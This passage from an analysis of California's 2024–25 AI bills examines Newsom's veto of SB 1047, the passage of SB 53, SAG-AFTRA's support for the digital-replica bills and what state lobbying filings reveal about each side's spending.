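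Finally, many opponents wanted the federal government to act instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. Industry groups pointed to the testing guidelines federal agencies were preparing and to companies' safety commitments to the White House. Supporters thought that waiting for a national law meant having none, because those commitments were voluntary and Republican leaders in Congress had promised to obstruct substantial AI regulation. Events have since favoured the supporters' view, as President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

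Amendments won over the main opponents of the replica bills but not those of SB 1047. A week after the August amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that SB 1047 was "fundamentally flawed" and that no amount of clarification could fix it. The day after the Legislature's final vote, the Software & Information Industry Association and allied technology trade groups asked Newsom to veto the bill in a letter, *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), warning of damage to innovation, the state's economy and national security.

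### Newsom's decision

Newsom first discussed the bill at length in the week he signed the replica laws, in an interview with Salesforce founder Marc Benioff at Dreamforce, the software company's annual conference. He said he felt a "deep sense of responsibility" to address some of the more extreme concerns about AI. But he worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers. He distinguished between demonstrable and hypothetical risks and said, "I can't solve for everything — what can we solve for?" He also said he wanted "to maintain our dominance", referring to California's position in AI.

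Supporters took this as a sign that Newsom would veto the bill. Lovely's anonymous source said that some of the celebrities felt "Newsom has played them" by signing the replica bills so publicly to make people think he had dealt with AI. Others still trusted him to sign. The complaint is second-hand, and there is no direct evidence that Newsom planned the ceremony for that purpose.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His reasons included the burden on AI companies, California's lead in the field and the possibility that the bill was too broad, according to The Verge's *California AI regulation news stories*. He also wrote that the bill could "give the public a false sense of security". He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might prove just as dangerous. It also applied regardless of whether a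 company was using its model in a high-risk setting.

These criticisms imply different remedies. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the remedy would seem to be a wider law, which would burden more companies. Newsom's point about high-risk settings is more consistent with the industry's case, since it favours regulating uses over models. However, it does not fit the harms in SB 1047 very well, because a regulator could not have classified the setting as high-risk in advance when someone uses a general-purpose chatbot to plan a biological attack.

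SAG-AFTRA does not seem to have published a statement on the veto. Its December list gives the bill's formal status, "Consideration of Governor's veto pending", without comment. The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but did not.

### SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise the state on rules for AI, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener drew on the group's work for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

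SAG-AFTRA has no known public position on SB 53. The union may have registered support with a legislative committee without publicising it, but there is no sign of a letter or call to members like those of September 2024. Its best-documented work on California AI legislation in 2025 concerned performers and other creative workers. It co-sponsored AB 412, Bauer-Kahan's bill to make developers more open about the copyrighted material they use to train generative AI, and sent representatives to the bill's launch in Sacramento on 18 March. The other sponsors were the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors.

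## What the lobbying records show and whether the union changed the outcome

California requires organisations that lobby its government to report what they spend, and the Secretary of State publishes the reports in an online database called Cal-Access. Even complete records would not show how hard SAG-AFTRA pushed for SB 1047 compared with its own two bills, because the state does not require organisations to break down their spending by bill.

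### What the quarterly reports contain

Lobbyists, lobbying firms and lobbyist employers file reports every quarter, according to the California Secretary of State's *The Lobbying Directory 2023-2024* (2023). A lobbyist is, broadly, someone paid to contact officials directly to influence a bill or regulation, and a lobbyist employer is an organisation that pays to lobby. The reports list the amounts and sources of payments, and the bills and agencies the filer lobbied.

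Much of the money spent on lobbying goes to lobbying firms, which took in more than $82 million in the second quarter of 2024, according to Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms topped $463 million*. Total lobbying spending that quarter was more than $131 million, according to LAist's *Lobbying activity this past summer cost a record-breaking $168 million* (2024).

A lobbying firm reports its fee from each client and lists the bills it lobbied on, but does not divide the fee among them. *SB 1327*, a page from the political data service California Target Book, collects filings that mention that bill. It shows that Meta paid the firm Axiom Advisors $48,000 for July to September 2024. Axiom listed seven bills, including SB 1047. An equal split would put just under $7,000 on SB 1047, but the firm could have devoted nearly all its time to that bill or almost none. The filings show how much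 a client spent on one bill only when they list no others. For example, Amazon paid Carter, Wetch & Associates $30,000 that quarter to work only on SB 1327, a proposed tax on technology platforms to support local news.

The lists of bills are not very precise either, and some filers probably copy them from earlier reports. Amazon's report for October to December 2024 includes SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed before the quarter began. California Target Book's *SB 1090* shows that TechEquity Collaborative, a nonprofit that campaigns for tech regulation, listed the same 40-plus measures for the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

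Few filers state whether they supported or opposed a bill. The California Land Title Association did, writing "Oppose" beside SB 1047 in a report reproduced in California Target Book's *AB 1008*. More typically, the California Labor Federation's report for the third quarter of 2024 lists AB 1836, AB 2602 and SB 1047 among 42 bills, with no position or cost for any. If SAG-AFTRA listed SB 1047 the same way, its report would show that the union lobbied on the bill, but not how much.

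### SAG-AFTRA's lobbyist and its spending

The state's 2023–24 directory shows that SAG-AFTRA lobbied in Sacramento through a firm, Broad & Gusman, and had no registered lobbyist on its own staff. Shane Gusman testified for the union on four bills between late April 2024 and the end of the session, according to CalMatters' *Screen Actors Guild*. They were AB 1836 (8 May), AB 2602 (19 June), AB 1856, on sexual deepfakes, and SB 1116, on unemployment pay for strikers.

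SB 1047 is not among them, although Assembly committees considered it during those months. This fits the other signs that the union joined that campaign late. It does not rule out earlier private lobbying, since a lobbyist can meet legislators without testifying.

SAG-AFTRA's own filings were not accessible, so its payments for each quarter of 2024 and whether it listed SB 1047 remain unconfirmed. CalMatters (2025) found that only two labour groups spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2024, the SEIU (nearly $3.4 million) and the California Teachers Association (more than $3.1 million). If CalMatters counted SAG-AFTRA as a labour group, the union spent no more than $1 million on all its state lobbying that year. CalMatters may not have done so, because lobbyist employers choose their own category in the state's records and a performers' union might have chosen entertainment.

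Organisations statewide reported spending roughly $540 million on lobbying in 2024, a record and up from $485 million the year before. Even $1 million would have been less than 0.2% of that. The statewide total is somewhat inflated because when a company pays a trade group to lobby, the company reports the payment and the trade group reports spending it.

Spending is also a poor guide to results. The Western States Petroleum Association spent $17.3 million in 2024, and the utility Pacific Gas & Electric spent nearly $3.6 million. CalMatters found that each got its way on about two-thirds of the bills it took a position on. The SEIU did slightly better, at nearly 70%. But CalMatters counted a supporter as successful if the Legislature passed the bill, even if the governor then vetoed it. By that measure, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, was a success for everyone who backed it.

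### What the technology industry spent

Several technology companies and trade groups hired lobbying firms that listed SB 1047 in their filings. The table gives some of the fees that California Target Book reproduces for July to September 2024, the quarter in which the Legislature passed the bill and Newsom vetoed it.

| Client | Lobbying firm | Fee | Bills listed, including SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
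| Amazon | Campbell Strategy & Advocacy | $60,000 | 10 |
| Amazon | Ballard Partners | $60,000 | 6, plus alcohol policy |
| Amazon | California Advisors | $60,000 | 20 |
| Meta | Axiom Advisors | $48,000 | 7 |
| Chamber of Progress | Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck | $45,000 | 10 |
| Thomson Reuters | Ellison Wilson Advocacy | $8,000 | 19 |

Meta and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, opposed SB 1047. The filings do not give Amazon's or Thomson Reuters's position. This list includes only filers that also named SB 1327, so it is not a full list of those who lobbied on SB 1047. Comparable figures for the bill's three sponsors are not available, so there is no reliable way to tell how far the industry outspent them.

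Google, which opposed SB 1047, reported spending more than $10.7 million in the third quarter, the largest quarterly sum from any filer in a decade. The money went mainly into a fight over whether platforms should pay news outlets, so it should not be counted as spending against SB 1047. LAist reports that most of it bought advertising through consulting firms. About $7 million of Google's spending for the year went through the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbied on AB 1836, SB 1047 and more than 20 other bills.

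### What the filings miss

Most of the performers' visible campaign for SB 1047 was unpaid work, such as posting videos or drafting an open letter. A union member who posts a video without pay is not a lobbyist, and a letter drafted by an unpaid signatory leaves little or no spending to report. Employers do report some paid public campaigning, as Google did with its advertising, so SAG-AFTRA might have had to report advertisements for the bill if it had bought any.

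The bill's opponents also had unpaid help, including from members of Congress and well-known researchers. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, warned on a podcast in June that the bill would have "rippling consequences" well beyond California. Cal-Access records don't measure either side's public persuasion.

Private lobbying is also hard to trace because California does not require lobbyists to disclose which offices or staff members they met, or employers to say which lobbyist worked on which bill. SAG-AFTRA says its secretary-treasurer lobbied the governor's office for the replica bills, but the state's records would not show whether she also raised SB 1047 there.

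### Did Newsom judge the bills on their merits?

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it was badly designed, and his remarks before the veto are consistent with that explanation. At Dreamforce, he distinguished between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. The replica bills addressed a demonstrable risk, since the imitation George Carlin special already existed, while no AI model had caused a disaster on the scale that SB 1047 addressed.

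However, a governor who had decided for political reasons would probably have given the same explanation. His later conduct is better evidence, but it is mixed. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet in 2025 he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest developers. SB 53 requires much less of them, though, which makes sense if his real concern was the burden on companies.

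Concern about that burden is hard to separate from politics. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, predicted the veto in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. He said Newsom saw the technology industry as "a crown jewel of California's economy". A governor can reasonably count economic damage against a bill, but the industry's lobbyists were making the same argument.

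The best evidence would be the analyses that state departments normally prepare for the governor before he acts on a bill. Newsom's explanation for vetoing SB 1047 would be much more convincing if those analyses recommended a veto on the grounds he later gave, and much less convincing if they recommended signing.

### Did the remaining opposition decide it?

By September the replica bills had few powerful opponents left, because amendments had satisfied the studios and record labels, but SB 1047 still had many. Pluribus News reported that more than 150 organisations and individuals had come out against it, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate analysis's tally. Lovely wrote that SB 1047 had provoked more resistance from industry than any other AI bill on Newsom's desk.

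Other bills that year followed a similar pattern. Bauer-Kahan withdrew a bill against discrimination by AI systems after the Senate drastically narrowed it. After amendments that closely followed Meta's recommendations, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal withdrew a bill that would have fined social media companies for harm to children.

In August, Newsom brokered a deal under which Google and the state would both contribute money to journalism and an AI accelerator. The deal replaced proposals to make Google and Meta fund local journalism, one of which SAG-AFTRA had supported. The result was much closer to what Google wanted than to what the union wanted.

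AB 1836 is the main problem for this explanation, because Newsom signed it even though technology trade groups opposed it to the end. But the bill threatened those groups much less than SB 1047 did, and the studios, which it affected most, had dropped their objections.

The number of opponents may also exaggerate how broad the opposition was. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute said venture capital firms had mobilised a network of AI companies against SB 1047, and that polls showed broad public support for AI safety rules. Klein and the institute supported the bill, but his point about the count is fair because companies that share an investor are not independent opponents.

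A researcher could test this explanation by recording who still opposed each of that session's AI bills when it reached Newsom. It would gain support if he mostly vetoed bills with serious opposition and signed equally demanding ones without it. The comparison would have to account for how demanding each bill was, because amendments that win over opponents often also fix real faults. Newsom could have signed AB 2602 both because it was a better bill by then and because the studios no longer objected to it.

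### Did he sign the replica bills to soften a veto?

The claim that Newsom signed the replica bills as "intentional misdirection" is based on an anonymous source Lovely quoted five days before the veto. The quote is evidence that some of the celebrities suspected this, but not that Newsom intended it.

The timing gives the suspicion some basis. Newsom signed the replica bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters 12 days before the veto and almost two weeks before his deadline. The union's letter supporting SB 1047 was already public, and he could have signed the bills in Sacramento without a ceremony.

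But Newsom had ample reason to sign the digital-replica bills anyway. Both had passed by wide margins, and the studios had dropped their objections. He also discussed his doubts about SB 1047 at length the same week, which suggests he was not trying to distract Hollywood from it. Shortly before that interview, he told the Los Angeles Times that he had not made a final decision. If he hoped to placate the performers, he had little success, because the open letter from Hollywood came a week later.

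A weaker version of the claim, that Newsom might have meant to sign the replica bills all along but chose the time and place to earn some goodwill before an unpopular veto, is harder to dismiss. Politicians often hold ceremonies with the people a law benefits, so the event alone can't show whether he did this. Messages between his office and the union about the arrangements might settle the question, as might proof that he had already decided on the veto by 17 September, but neither appears to have become public. On present evidence, misdirection might explain why he held the ceremony, but it does little to explain why he signed the bills.

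### What difference the union made

SAG-AFTRA's influence is easiest to see in AB 2602. Its forerunner, AB 459, stalled in 2023 despite the union's support. By the time AB 2602 passed, Kalra could meet the studios' objections with wording from the strike contract they had signed. The union had negotiated that contract and also accepted a narrower bill. The comparison is imperfect because AB 459 did not cover replicas until late in the session, which left little time to pass it. Still, without SAG-AFTRA, Newsom probably would not have had AB 2602 to sign.

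After the Senate passed AB 1836, SAG-AFTRA said that both replica bills had been "a legislative priority for the union". It publicly backed SB 1047 only at the end, when Newsom's decision was the only one left to influence. The union's letter may have made that decision harder, but there is no evidence that it did. The SEIU, which had the largest reported lobbying budget of any California labour group, had supported the bill for months and could not prevent the veto either.
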